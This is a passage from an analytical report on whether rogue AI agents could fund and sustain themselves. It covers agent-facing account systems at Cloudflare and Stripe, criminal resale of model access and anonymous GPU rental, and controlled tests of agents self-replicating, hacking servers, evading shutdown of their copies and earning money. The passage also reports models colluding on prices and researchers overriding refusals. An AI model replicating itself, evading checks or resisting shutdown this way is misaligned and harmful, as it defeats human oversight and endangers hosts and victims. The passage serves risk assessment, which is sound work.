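Qu and colleagues therefore want anyone who materially helps to deploy an agent or benefits from it to remain liable, especially if the agent lacks required safeguards. The victims could then pursue the developer for the remaining $195,000. If the agent were also required to carry $50,000 of insurance, they would get at least $55,000, even if the developer could not be found.

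This works for an agent whose developer can be identified and has money. It works less well for a true rogue operation, which may have copied itself without help and shares its profits with nobody. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that legal risk may not deter people who release agents anonymously, out of ideology or as an experiment.

Giving AI agents limited legal personality could also weaken an existing chokepoint. If agents could hold bank accounts themselves, an operation would no longer need a human nominee who might betray it. The law could compensate by requiring registration, insurance and a way to freeze an agent's funds, but an unregistered agent could still pretend to be human.

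### Accounts for agents

In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for hosting and protecting websites, announced that an agent could now open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain and put a website online. It developed the system with Stripe, whose version is called Stripe Projects.

The process starts when a human logs in to Stripe. The agent picks a service from a catalogue, and Stripe vouches for the user's identity to Cloudflare. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one automatically and gives the agent a password-like token. Stripe also sends a payment token, so the agent never sees the card number. The human must also accept Cloudflare's terms and, if necessary, add a payment method, but no other step requires a person.

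It is less clear how much Stripe knows about that person. Its terms require accurate information and state that Stripe "may verify your identity", but do not oblige it to. Stripe passes the supplier details such as a name, an email address and an account number. Cloudflare thus relies on a check that Stripe may not have made, although the payment card at least connects the account to a bank.

Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to vouch for them as Stripe does. A platform that had only confirmed an email address would offer much weaker assurance than a payments company. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to get in touch, so it can presumably turn down careless ones, but the announcement includes no minimum standard for identity checks.

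Stripe limits an agent's spending to $100 a month with each supplier unless the user changes the limit. At the $75 a day that Bollinger and colleagues estimated for a very active agent, $100 would last 32 hours. Banna, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, reports that the service now includes 49 suppliers. Under the default limits, an agent could spend $4,900 a month across all of them, though few would be useful for running a model.

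These limits protect a user from his own agent. An operation that controlled the Stripe account itself, for instance through a nominee's login, could raise them. The card issuer and the suppliers could still refuse payments.

### Accounts that last an hour

Cloudflare went further in June by introducing accounts that an agent can create without any human signing up (*Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments*, 2026). In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque describe ordinary registration as a wall built for humans and worry that an agent stuck there may choose another company's service.

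A temporary Cloudflare account disappears after 60 minutes unless somebody claims it by signing in or creating a normal account. Until then, the agent can change and republish its website any number of times. If nobody claims the account in time, the agent can request another.

The accounts are too small and short-lived for most of what a rogue operation needs. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists a limit of 1,000 website files and one 100-megabyte database, and the supported services include no GPUs. Each account lasts an hour, so a business that stayed online this way would need 24 accounts a day and would have to move its data each time. Cloudflare also limits how often new accounts can be created and may reject requests that look abusive. An hour could still be enough for a fraud that sends victims to a web page and needs them to respond at once.

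Before it opens a temporary account, Cloudflare makes the agent's computer solve a puzzle, which in the documented example consists of 16 million calculations in sequence. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds. The puzzle is meant for software to solve, unlike older tests, such as picking out traffic lights in photographs, which were meant to keep software out. It means that opening accounts by the thousand takes more computing, but it does not establish who is requesting them.

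Qu and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They suggest extra costs for fully automated customers, tests that distinguish humans from machines in sensitive settings, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how agents acquire resources. Such monitoring is becoming harder as agents become normal customers. Banna reports that agents make 70% of the requests for resources that reach Stripe through its command-line tool. A host can therefore no longer treat automation itself as suspicious and has to look for signs of crime.

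The 2024 proposal would also have been hard to combine with temporary accounts, because it covers free trials and requires a provider to establish whether a customer is foreign before opening an account. Cloudflare might argue that its service is outside the definition, since commenters disagreed about whether the rules should extend beyond basic server rental. If the definition did include Cloudflare's service, an agent could no longer get an account there without saying whom it worked for.

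### Who remains answerable

Stripe's terms make a user responsible for every purchase their agent makes "as if you had taken the action yourself". This applies even if the user never approved the purchase, or if the agent misunderstood its instructions or made something up. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. The user alone is responsible for withdrawing the agent's authority.

In a separate agreement, Stripe (2026) requires each supplier to make sure it has the permissions and legal basis to act on an agent's request. The supplier is also the seller of record, so a dispute over a server is between the supplier and the user. Stripe accepts no responsibility for the agent or the supplier's service.

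An ordinary developer clearly owes whatever his agent spends, even if it buys forty domains by mistake or he loses interest and leaves it running. An abandoned agent could keep running for a while, but it would stop when his card expired or the bank declined a payment, unless it found another source of funds.

A nominee who lends his account to an AI takes on the same responsibility. He may have agreed to it for $15 without knowing what the AI would buy. Nominees who understood that responsibility would probably ask for more money, which would raise the operation's costs. But many will not read the terms, and a nominee who owes a supplier thousands of dollars may be unable to pay.

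The contract is less useful to victims of a crime. Stripe's terms give third parties no rights, so somebody defrauded by the agent could not sue the user under the clause that makes him responsible. The victim would have to show that the user was liable under ordinary law, for example for negligence. A prosecutor would usually have to prove more, such as that the user knew what the agent was doing.

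If the operation signed up with an invented identity, nobody is answerable. The contract names a customer who does not exist, and an AI that clicks "accept" cannot take that customer's place. A temporary account has the same problem from the start. Cloudflare's tool displays a message that continuing means accepting the terms, but an agent with no human behind it may be the only one to read it. Ronald Simons, the founder of a company called Treenia, asked more broadly how anyone will establish lasting ownership and accountability for infrastructure that agents create and manage (quoted in InfoQ, 2026).

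The companies can still cut the operation off. Stripe reserves the right to end anyone's access at any time, with or without a reason, and Cloudflare automatically deletes an unclaimed account. Neither needs to know who the customer is, or whether it is human. Identity matters more for keeping the customer from returning, because a host that has closed an anonymous account cannot reliably recognise the same customer when it applies for another.

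## Whether crime-as-a-service markets would route around the checks

An operation that fails an identity check can look for a seller who doesn't require one. Criminals have long bought services from other criminals when banks and hosting companies turned them away, and some legal computing markets don't require customers to identify themselves. An AI could probably buy access to a hosted model very cheaply this way, but it would still depend on the company that runs the model. To avoid that dependence, it would have to rent machines to run an open-weight model, and machines that can run the strongest ones are scarce and expensive.

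### The case for routing around

Qu and colleagues think that central control can make self-funding agents rarer but cannot rule them out, because agents can use several hosts and pay from their own wallets. They also think an agent doesn't have to be profitable all the time, and that one narrow line of work may be enough. They add that even a few such agents could matter, because early malware and botnets (networks of hacked computers) also looked marginal at first.

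They think developers have a motive to help. Many of the risks to an agent that earns money come from platforms, which may suspend its account, slow its requests or change their rules. Developers who make the agent less dependent on any one platform protect their income, though they give up some control. If so, people with money and legal identities may find the tolerant suppliers long before the agent operates on its own.

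In a podcast interview, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), cryptocurrency investor Haseeb Qureshi argues that an AI agent can commit crimes more easily than a person can, because nobody can put it in jail. He thinks the FBI would not know which server farm to search, since the agent could hide behind a privacy service that doesn't check identities. Cryptocurrency also suits software, which can read the code of a transaction better than most people can.

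Qureshi arrives at crime by ruling out the legal ways an agent could make money. An agent that runs on a commercial model and takes a job is in effect reselling that model's computing, which the customer could buy directly from the provider. Trading fails too, because if an unmodified model could make money on the markets, a large trading firm would run thousands of copies on faster connections and take the profit first. To make money legally, an agent needs something the other copies lack, such as an unusual idea from the person who launched it.

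But the same competition should affect crime. Human criminals can use the same models, and they can also open bank accounts and meet their suppliers in person. An AI can't be imprisoned, which gives it an advantage over people who fear prison, but a much smaller one over criminals in countries where arrest is unlikely. Whoever rents it a server can still be imprisoned.

Both arguments hold only if enough sellers will accept a customer who has nothing but cryptocurrency. Demand from legal customers may well attract such sellers. Qureshi expects cautious companies to keep asking a human to approve each purchase, while enthusiasts let their agents pay each other in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. A rogue operation could then buy from the sellers who serve the enthusiasts, without using a criminal forum.

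### What criminals sell each other

Criminal markets mostly sell what human criminals want. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) cites an earlier study of one marketplace where the vast majority of services involved botnets, reputation boosting or flooding websites with traffic. On a German-language forum for stolen card numbers, 334 of 9,923 sale listings (3%) offered data taken from victims' computers. A botnet of home computers can send spam but could not run a large model.

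The review also cites research that found that administering a botnet is a burden and a weak point that police could target. If AI took over this work for the sellers, criminal services could become cheaper and more reliable for every buyer, including a rogue operation.

Access to AI models is a newer product. Okta, a company that sells login software, found more than half a dozen services advertising it on criminal forums and messaging platforms, and considers these a fraction of the total. The table compares their prices with those of services from earlier sections.

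| Service | Price | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Resold access to hosted models | 70–90% below the official price | Nearly 900 active users at one seller |
| Ready-made account with an AI video company | $40 | One offer, which was a fraud |
| Verified account on a financial platform | $150 | 35 applications for one job offer |
| Server that tolerates abuse (MaxiDed, closed in 2018) | 40–54% above an ordinary server | $3.4 million in revenue over seven years |

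Resellers of model access can offer a discount because they often haven't paid full price for it, whereas MaxiDed's merchants paid ordinary hosts for their servers.

### Cut-price access to hosted models

Resellers get AI access mainly by registering fake accounts to collect free credits or by taking over other people's accounts, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026). The buyer pays in cryptocurrency and sends requests to the reseller, which passes them on to the AI company. Okta notes that many resellers ask for no personal information.

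One reseller charged 5–15% of the official price. At that rate, the very active agent that would normally cost $75 a day would cost about $4–11 a day. In the earlier worked example, an instance earned $60 a day, paid $30 a day for computing and needed 4.33 days to fund a successor. An 80% discount would cut its computing bill to $6 a day and the time needed to fund a successor to 2.4 days. For an operation that uses a hosted model, the criminal market may be cheaper than the legal one.

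But a reseller that relies on free credits might struggle to supply such a heavy user. Okta describes one cloud company that gave new customers $100 in credit, and another $100 for completing certain activities. At $75 a day, a single agent would use up about 270 credits of $100 a year. Two resellers whose user counts Okta could see had fewer than 1,000 users each, most of whom presumably used far less. Cloud companies could shrink this supply without identifying rogue agents, by making free credits smaller or harder to get.

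Stolen accounts can supply more before anyone notices. Kirk describes a software architect who received a bill for $25,000 and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million. At official prices, $1 million would run about 36 very active agents for a year. Stolen logins are also plentiful. In August 2026, somebody released data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, and Kirk reports that it contained thousands of still-working login tokens for technology and AI companies. It contained only dozens of working keys that give programs lasting access, which would probably be more useful to an agent running all day.

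A reseller also hides the operation among its other customers. The AI company sees only the reseller's accounts, and Kirk warns that investigators will find it much harder to trace crimes committed through stolen access. But every request still runs on the AI company's machines. If the company bans the reseller's accounts, all the reseller's customers lose service at once, unless the reseller has spare accounts or can switch them to another company's model. AI companies are also making new accounts harder to open. According to Okta, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie.

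The reseller is another danger, because it can read everything its customers send. A human criminal who buys such access reveals only what he types, but an AI that does all its thinking through the reseller would reveal its plans, its notes on past work and perhaps the keys to its wallet. The reseller could sell this information, offer it to the police or take the money.

### Customers whom the AI companies refuse

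American AI companies do not sell to customers in China and several other countries, and many people there have found a way around this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Of 92 research projects that called a commercial model in their code, all from two conferences, 21 (23%) used a shadow API. The team then traced the same web addresses through other public code and found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Most of the researchers who wrote these papers worked in places such as China.

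The ban did not keep these researchers from using the services, but some may not have received the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections from three of the services. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model by its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, one of Google's models got 84% right when Zhang's team reached it through Google and about 37% through the shadow services. The three services were popular, and the other 14 could be better or worse.

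A weaker model can lose an operation more revenue than the discount saves. In the worked example, an 80% discount is worth having only if daily revenue falls by less than 40%, from $60 to something above $36. The operation could test its supplier regularly, but the supplier may switch models after passing a test. The test would also have to run as a fixed program, because otherwise the substitute model would be judging its own answers.

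Academic customers are also easier to serve than a rogue operation would be. They break a company's terms of service, but police have little reason to pursue them. A reseller that supplies students might drop a customer if it knew that the customer's frauds were attracting police attention.

### How much computing is for rent without an identity check

With an open-weight model, the operation would not depend on the AI company if it could rent suitable machines. One decentralised network requires no identity check from customers or server owners, according to Own Your Mind, a website that rates such projects. The network is small. The research firm Messari, cited by TokenPost, counted an average of 58 active providers and 334 available GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with 84 GPUs in use. Customers spent $253,250 on leases that quarter, or about $2,800 a day, which would pay for 37 very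 active agents at $75 a day each. By late June the network had 249 GPUs, with 119 in use, according to indiebuidl (2026), a personal website.

The strongest open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or at least sixteen of the older B200s. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how a user ran it on sixteen H200s, which are older still, in two linked servers.

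The decentralised network might have had room for one copy of Kimi K3. In early 2026 its developers asked for community funds to keep 64 H200s, 24 H100s and 32 A100s online, because the contracts with their owners were about to expire. *Prop 315*, the funding request, reported that average use of the H200s over the previous year was 57%. At that rate about 27 of the 64 would be free, enough for one copy but not two. Sixteen of those 27 would also have to be in well-connected servers, because communication over the public internet would be far too slow.

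The budget in the request was $2.00 an hour for an H200, $1.50 for an H100 and, in an earlier round, $0.60 for an RTX 5090, a powerful consumer graphics card.

| Model | Hardware | Cost per day | Instances that must share it to pay $30 or less each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 H200s | $768 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.6, an older model | 8 H100s | $288 | 10 |
| A small model | 1 RTX 5090 | $14 | 1 |

The hardware details for the older model come from GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs*. Several instances can technically share a server, because it can answer many requests at once. But if 26 instances share one, they all stop together when its owner ends the lease.

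Advertised machines may also be hard to get. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried the network for *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU clouds. They could not rent an H100 or H200, and they waited a few hours for a cheaper consumer card without receiving an offer. They concluded that the network was basically not ready for any work.

Other networks may be much larger, but their figures are less reliable. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that one has computing power equal to more than 12,000 H100s, including over 9,000 chips with large memories. If those chips were idle and suitably grouped, they could run more than 500 copies of Kimi K3. But Own Your Mind found that another market had 327,000 registered GPUs and only about 6,720 verified as active each day, after an attacker registered fake machines. Even 6,720 is 27 times what the first network had in June, so the first network's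 size does not set an upper limit on what is available.

A market open to any customer can still have a central operator. Own Your Mind notes that the market with 6,720 active GPUs draws machines from more than 138 countries but runs on a centralised platform. A court could presumably order the platform's operator to refuse certain customers or keep records of them. The smaller network has no operator between customer and server, but the police could still approach its 58 providers one by one.

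### Small models and automatic replacement

Supply is more plentiful for models that fit on one consumer graphics card. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes an open market that would start with these models. Owners of idle cards have already paid for them, so they can sell computing for little more than the price of electricity. The first jobs would be ones that can wait a few seconds, such as translating documents, labelling data and background tasks for agents.

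A rogue operation could use a market like this for much of its routine work, such as drafting messages or sorting replies. But relying on small models for everything would put it at a disadvantage, because legal companies and human criminals would compete with it using stronger ones, and banks would use stronger ones to look for fraud. A model that could have been very profitable three years earlier may earn almost nothing once everybody has a better one. The size of this disadvantage depends on the gap between small and large models, which might narrow.

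An agent can already replace its own servers on a market without identity checks. Javed (2026), in the network's *Q1 2026 Report*, describes an agent that won third place at a hackathon. Every 30 seconds, it checks whether a group of services is running. If one fails and the agent is more than 70% confident of the cause, it closes the old server, accepts an offer for a new one and waits until the service is back, all without asking anyone. It uses Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly small open-weight model. But its developers designed it for ordinary breakdowns, and a provider that wanted to remove an agent might also warn other providers.

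### Competing with everyone else for GPUs

Scarcity can restrict an operation even where no law or identity check does, because a host with a waiting list has little reason to risk taking a customer who can't say who he is. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the GPU rental capacity due to come online before August or September. In August, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported that CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud, had an order backlog of $104 billion.

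Small buyers are also exposed to sudden price rises. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examines a cryptocurrency that people mine with GPUs. The price of cheap GPUs on one rental market had been stable at $0.15 for six months, but after a new mining program came out in May 2026, it rose by 90% within two weeks. The share of GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%. The paper tentatively attributes these increases to the new program but does not rule out other sources of demand.

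A 90% price rise would be very damaging to the instance in the worked example, even if no gatekeeper acted. Its computing bill would go from $30 to $57 a day, leaving a daily margin of $3, and it would need 43 days instead of 4.33 to fund a successor. An operation with savings could wait for prices to fall, and one that earned $300 a day from fraud would barely be affected.

### Sellers who cheat

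Criminal sellers often cheat their customers. Okta investigated a seller who offered an account with an AI video company for $40 and falsely claimed that its free trial would turn into a paid membership. The seller had a history of defrauding customers, and a well-known criminal forum had banned him.

Neither an AI nor most human buyers can sue a seller like this. Zhang and colleagues found no verifiable identity for the operators of 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, so even a customer with a lawyer would not have known whom to sue. Human criminals have some other options, such as threatening the seller or buying only from friends. An AI could complain on a forum like anyone else, but it would have to keep one identity long enough for other members to take its complaints seriously.

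Cheating by sellers raises the cost of accounts more than it prevents purchases. In the worked example, a new instance costs $130, of which $40 is for the account. If sellers cheat on half of all purchases, a working account costs $80 on average and a new instance costs $170. An instance then needs 5.67 days to fund a successor instead of 4.33. If accounts last ten days, the lineage stops growing only when a new instance costs $300, so a working account would have to cost $210. Sellers would have to cheat on 81% of purchases to raise the average cost that high.

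The calculation assumes that a dishonest seller takes only the price of the account. A nominee who empties a company's bank account, or a reseller who copies a wallet key, can take far more. Unlike the $40 lost on a fake account, these losses grow with the operation's wealth. A sensible operation would therefore keep little money within reach of any one supplier, which would require more wallets, accounts and suppliers.

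In markets for computing, good design can partly replace the courts. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, the market holds back each machine owner's pay for a while and repeats a few jobs to check the results. Suppose it checks one job in a thousand and detects 90% of the bad results it checks. A machine that does 2,000 jobs a day and cheats on all of them would be caught 1.8 times a day on average. Holding back about half a day's pay is enough to make cheating unprofitable, and a seven-day delay holds back more than ten times that amount.

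This, like escrow on a blockchain, protects a customer only where software can check the result. Qureshi thinks agents will be more comfortable than people with contracts written in code, but he admits that his investment firm also signs an ordinary legal contract when it buys digital tokens, in case something goes wrong with the code.

### After a market closes

Police sometimes close the market itself, as they did with MaxiDed. The records they seize can provide evidence of a customer's past purchases, even if the customer has done nothing wrong recently. Markets also disappear without police action. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper, two of them during the measurements. Customers with unused credit probably lost it.

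When a criminal market closes, its buyers can usually move to another. Silk Road was an anonymous online market for drugs and other illegal goods until the FBI closed it in 2013. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) reports that many more markets, and more varied ones, became prominent afterwards. One successor, Silk Road 2.0, appeared in less than a month. This supports Qu and colleagues, because ordinary customers' demand revived the trade and a rogue operation could have used the new markets too.

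However, a month is a long time for an AI operation to go without new accounts. Suppose it has 20 instances, each of which runs for ten days on average before being closed at random, and it buys all its replacement accounts from one market. If that market closes and the operation takes 30 days to find another supplier, about one of the 20 instances will still be running on average, and there is a 36% chance that none will. If it takes two days, about 16 will survive. A human buyer can live on savings for a month and then return to the new market. An AI could also return after a month if it had left a backup, some money and a program to restart it on a machine that nobody shut down in the meantime.

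## What controlled tests show about agents earning money and obtaining machines

Tolerant hosts and resellers are useful only to an operation that can earn money and set up new machines by itself. Researchers have tested agents on parts of this since 2023. In most tests, the researchers supply whatever a gatekeeper would normally control, such as an account or permission to use a machine. The tests therefore measure technical skill more than the ability to get past gatekeepers such as banks.

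### The first tests, in 2023

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, spend it on computing power, install itself on new machines, and try something else when a strategy fails. It does not need to be able to escape from its developer, since somebody might leak or steal the model's files.

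The researchers gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts, all on simple tasks such as finding a password in a file or making a phone call through an online service. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but couldn't work out how to access it, and the other three didn't create one. No agent got a small language model running on a rented server, even though the researchers supplied a cloud account.

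The agents were especially bad at opening accounts with services such as email providers, so the researchers gave them accounts for most tasks. In a phishing test, one agent tried to register with two hosting companies using a made-up email address. A security check stopped it at the first, and at the second it kept clicking on the wrong part of the page.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate autonomously, but that the tests could not rule out that ability in the next generation of models.

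### Copying within a cluster

Two years later, many models could install a working copy in a prepared environment. In *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, eight models completed 26 of 40 combinations of model and task (65%).

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when their copies are repeatedly shut down. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines that share work, and had instructions to keep the service continuously available. An automated process regularly shut down some of the agent's copies to save resources. The instructions warned the agent about this but did not tell it to copy itself. To pass, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process did not target.

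Of the 21 model variants, 18 started new copies in at least some runs, but only seven ever moved to a separate service.

| Model | Started a new copy | Moved to a separate service | Tried to run more than three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

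Several capable models kept adding copies to the shrinking service. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate service, but then saw that the old one was still losing copies and needlessly created another. Most of these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

A rogue operation would make a similar mistake if it kept opening accounts with a host that was closing them all. But changing hosts is harder than what the agents did in this test, because they already had access to the cluster and paid for nothing. The automated process also targeted only the original service, whereas a host's fraud team could look for a replacement and close it too.

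### Breaking into other machines

An operation that steals computing has to break into machines as well as copy files. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of an open-weight model there, without human help. When runs in which the model refused are excluded, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These hosted models had no access to their own files, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

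Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of attempts. In a longer test, it spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy breaking into the next machine.

The computing for a new copy would cost at most about $6. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one GPU that rents for $1–2 an hour, a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and at a 33% success rate a new copy would take about three attempts. The earlier worked example assumed $130 for finding the next victim and breaking in. If real servers were as weak as the test servers, nearly all of that money would go on finding them.

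Real servers are usually better protected than the test targets, each of which had one simple flaw, no defensive software and login details that real websites rarely expose. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that machine had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues expect that finding such machines on the open internet would be the main bottleneck. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about AI spreading on its own.

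Once inside a company's systems, a copy might have enough time to pay for itself. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intruder, and in the worked example a theft had to last only 2.17 days on average to break even. However, a language model occupying an expensive GPU is probably easier to notice than most intruders.

### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether agents can do work that people pay for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis, supplied by freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

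The best agent in the index's 2025 paper, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the highest score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 had earlier scored 16.1%, but on only 218 of the 240 projects, because American export controls had interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (2026).

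Better conditions account for some of the improvement. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, a higher spending limit, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The table compares each agent's spending limit with its expected income, which is its success rate multiplied by the price the professional charged. This calculation assumes that agents do equally well on cheap and expensive projects.

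| Agent | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Expected income at the median price ($200) | Expected income at the average price ($633) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $5 | $16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $13 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $100 |

If every project used up its spending limit, only Opus 4.8 would cover its costs, and only at the average price. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. An operation could also accept only the kinds of work it does well, or buy model access from a reseller. At an 80% discount, each Fable 5 project would cost at most $30, less than its expected income even at the median price. But clients paid these prices to people, and competition between agents would probably lower them.

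Scale Labs' own measure of cost savings counts a failed project as a saving of zero, not a loss. It therefore leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, which an operation would have to cover to meet the break-even condition. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues listed the lack of comprehensive tests that measure revenue and running costs together as an obstacle to judging whether agents can support themselves.

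An agent may also struggle to tell which of its work is good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%, so the humans rejected more than half of the projects the judge accepted. In another case, GPT-5.5 presented a convincing picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, while the actual 3D model was crude. An operation that delivered such work would get complaints and refund demands, and the freelance platform might close its account.

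The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's job. It excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients or take a long time to evaluate, and the agent does not have to win contracts or collect payment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

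Newer models have done fairly well on less tidy work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average on tasks that their research group does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. This score is not comparable with a success rate on the index, because a client may pay nothing for work that is two-thirds right.

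### Simulated and real businesses

Running a business takes longer than a freelance project, and mistakes may take months to show. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agents set prices, bought advertising and negotiated with large customers. They had to infer how satisfied customers were from sales figures and social media posts.

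Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished their best run with more than $1 million, and even the strongest models did not consistently make a profit over three runs. Many other models went bankrupt. Opus 4.8 attracted more customers than Fable 5 at first but had lost them all by midway through the simulation.

A program with fixed rules and no language model beat them all. A rogue operation could likewise leave routine decisions to an ordinary program, as Dogariu and Pouwelse's self-copying servers do. But whoever wrote the program's rules presumably knew how the company simulation worked, and nobody has that advantage in a real market.

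Vending-Bench, by the testing company Andon Labs, simulates a simpler business, running a vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. In a competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about $31 per simulated day, including its starting money.

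The competing models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The New York bookmakers Reuter studied also had trouble holding rivals to an agreed price, so replacing people with AI does not by itself make a cartel stable.

Simulated suppliers can be easier to deal with than real ones. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the supplier and may reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. In their own simulation, fixed rules decide almost every outcome.

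Two tests with real money went less well, though they used older models. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described it as close to success but prone to strange failures. Futurism reports that two agents running a newspaper's vending kiosk started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In both cases the human hosts provided the premises.

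### Missing gatekeepers

None of these tests required an agent to pass a real identity check. The 2023 attempts to register with hosting companies came closest, but they failed before anyone asked for a document. Later agents got access from the researchers or broke into machines, so their higher scores are not evidence that agents have become better at opening accounts.

The business simulations also leave out gatekeepers that withdraw service after granting it. In *CEO-BENCH*, a run ends early only if the company runs out of cash. A real criminal business could have plenty of cash and still lose its bank. Every 35 days, the shop in the earlier example lost its merchant account and the money held back, which would mean 14 closures in 500 days. A simulation could include such closures and the days or weeks it takes to open a new account. It would then test whether an agent keeps spare accounts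 and reserves, which matters more to an illegal business than to a legal one.

### Unable or unwilling

An agent may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to try. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure only ability, so they overrode refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a researcher changed the sentence into a promise to make a plan and let it continue. In one phishing test this happened ten times, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions.

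Air and colleagues let refusals stand and counted them separately.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Success when it tried | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |

GPT-5.1 refused a third of the time, but this didn't lower its success rate because it never succeeded when it tried. GPT-5.4's refusals cut its overall success rate by more than half.

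The success rate of agents that tried is probably the better guide to what an existing rogue operation could do, because a model that reliably refused to break the law would be unlikely to run one. Refusals could still slow the operation down, although it might give the refused step to another model. Refusals are also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time when told to attack the first server in a chain, never at the second and 78% at the third. Anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can remove its refusals with further training.

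The tests provide no such figures for identity checks. An agent may stop when a bank asks for a passport because it has none to show or because it refuses to forge one. The 2023 tests cannot distinguish inability from refusal even for a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, because a researcher ended the only browsing session that encountered one. If agents stop because they refuse to forge documents, a bank's check could fail as soon as an operation switches to a model that will forge them, even if that model is no more capable.

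## What AI agents have done in real incidents

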